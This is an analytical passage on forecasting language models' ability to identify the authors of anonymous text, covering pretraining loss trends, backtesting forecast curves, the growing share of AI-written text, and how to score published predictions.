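Pretraining loss has recently attracted the most interest. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The post included OpenAI's own results.

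Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed those results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The results cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same collection of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%.

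If models get better at identifying a text's author as their loss falls, a forecast based on models from before 2026 would be far too low. But the faster pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that a backlog of research then arrived all at once, which would make some of the acceleration catching up.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a finished model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but isn't affected by the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much this matters using 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the capability index.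 At the same loss, the index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as it rose for the best open models. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures come only from code.

METR's capability measures didn't show the same break as the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text, which loss doesn't measure.

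There is reason to expect loss to matter for naming authors, because a model acquires most of its information about writers during pretraining. But average loss over millions of lines of code measures that information only indirectly. A more direct measure would be the total drop, in bits, in a base model's loss on a text when the author's name is placed before it. This would measure how strongly the model associates the text with that person. Only people with access to base models and their probabilities could calculate it, in most cases the developers.

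### Testing forecasts on later models

A curve that fits past scores well can still forecast badly. Researchers can check by hiding the newest models from the curve:

1. Fit the curve using only models released before a certain date.
2. Write down a predicted score and a margin of error for each later model, before looking at its result.
3. Compare the errors with those of a simple rule, such as "the next model will score the same as the last one".
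4. Move the date forward and repeat.

Forecasters should also try fitting the curve without any of one company's models, because models from the same company probably share training data and the curve can fit patterns specific to that company.

The series on human and AI text allows a trial run. A straight line through the six main GPT releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, plotted against release date, gives these predictions for the next four:

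| Model | Average of the four groups: predicted | Actual | All documents: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.9% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.3% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 76.1% | 82.7% | 89.4% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 76.1% | 80.1% | 89.4% | 84.3% |

The forecasts missed by an average of 8.8 points on the first score and 3.5 on the second, even though the models and answers were the same. Most of the difference comes from the 50 stories that make up a quarter of the first score. Both lines were more accurate than assuming that the next model will score the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. That assumption missed by 15.9 and 8.1 points.

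The line for all documents had also begun to overshoot, and it would pass 100% in the spring of 2027. A curve that levels off would probably predict better, but it is hard to tell from the six earlier scores where it should level off. Forecasting the ability to name people would be difficult for the same reason.

### Changes in what people write

The risk to writers can fall even as models get better at inferring hidden attributes, because the way people write also changes. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31.1% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026. As more people let AI write for them, new texts will contain fewer clues about those people.

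Example – More reviews by AI

Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 39.3% of the public reviews that Pangram did not flag as AI-written and 3.5% of the reviews it flagged. Pangram flagged about half of the reviews, so the overall score was 21.4%. If the flagged share rose to 75%, the same model's score would fall to 12.5%. To keep the score at 21.4%, the model would then have to name the reviewer for 75% of the unflagged reviews.

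A person's exposure will also change. If they keep posting, each new model will have more of their text to learn from. Deleting posts may reduce how much future models learn about them, but it won't affect existing models. If an AI writes much of the new text under a person's name, that text may teach models little about how the person writes.

A series therefore needs both a fixed set of texts, to show how the models change, and a new set each year, to show how exposed people are now. Testing several old models on every new set would separate changes in the models from changes in the texts. If an old model's score falls from one year's texts to the next, the texts have become harder for it.

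### Published forecasts

Forecasts of this ability tend to be vague. Desai and colleagues write that using models to detect authorship "shows no signs of plateauing" and expect the risk to anonymity to grow as models improve, but they give no date or score.

In April 2026 Piper predicted that "within a year or two" a company would be able to paste a former employee's detailed anonymous review into an AI and learn who wrote it. Piper said the timing would depend on how much information the model has about the person and how much anonymous text they wrote.

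This forecast would be hard to score. It sets no accuracy threshold, so a company that recognized one reviewer in ten could count as a success or a failure. The task also differs from the open-world tests because an employer knows who used to work there. Picking one of 50 former employees takes 5.6 bits of information, far less than picking one person from the whole internet, so the forecast could come true for small firms while open-world scores barely improved. However, a name on a staff list doesn't help if the model has no information about how that person writes.

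Example – A forecast that could be scored

"By December 31, 2027, a publicly available model will name the writers of at least 25% of unpublished 200-word texts by people who made between 1 and 50 public posts in the previous year, with no web access and no list of names."

The nearest existing figure is Fable 5.2's 12.8% on Reddit comments by users with 1 to 50 posts and comments in the same forum. Those comments had at least 200 words and were about the forum's usual subjects, so private texts on other subjects would probably be harder. Testing Fable 5.2 and several older models on those private texts would help in estimating the forecast's probability.
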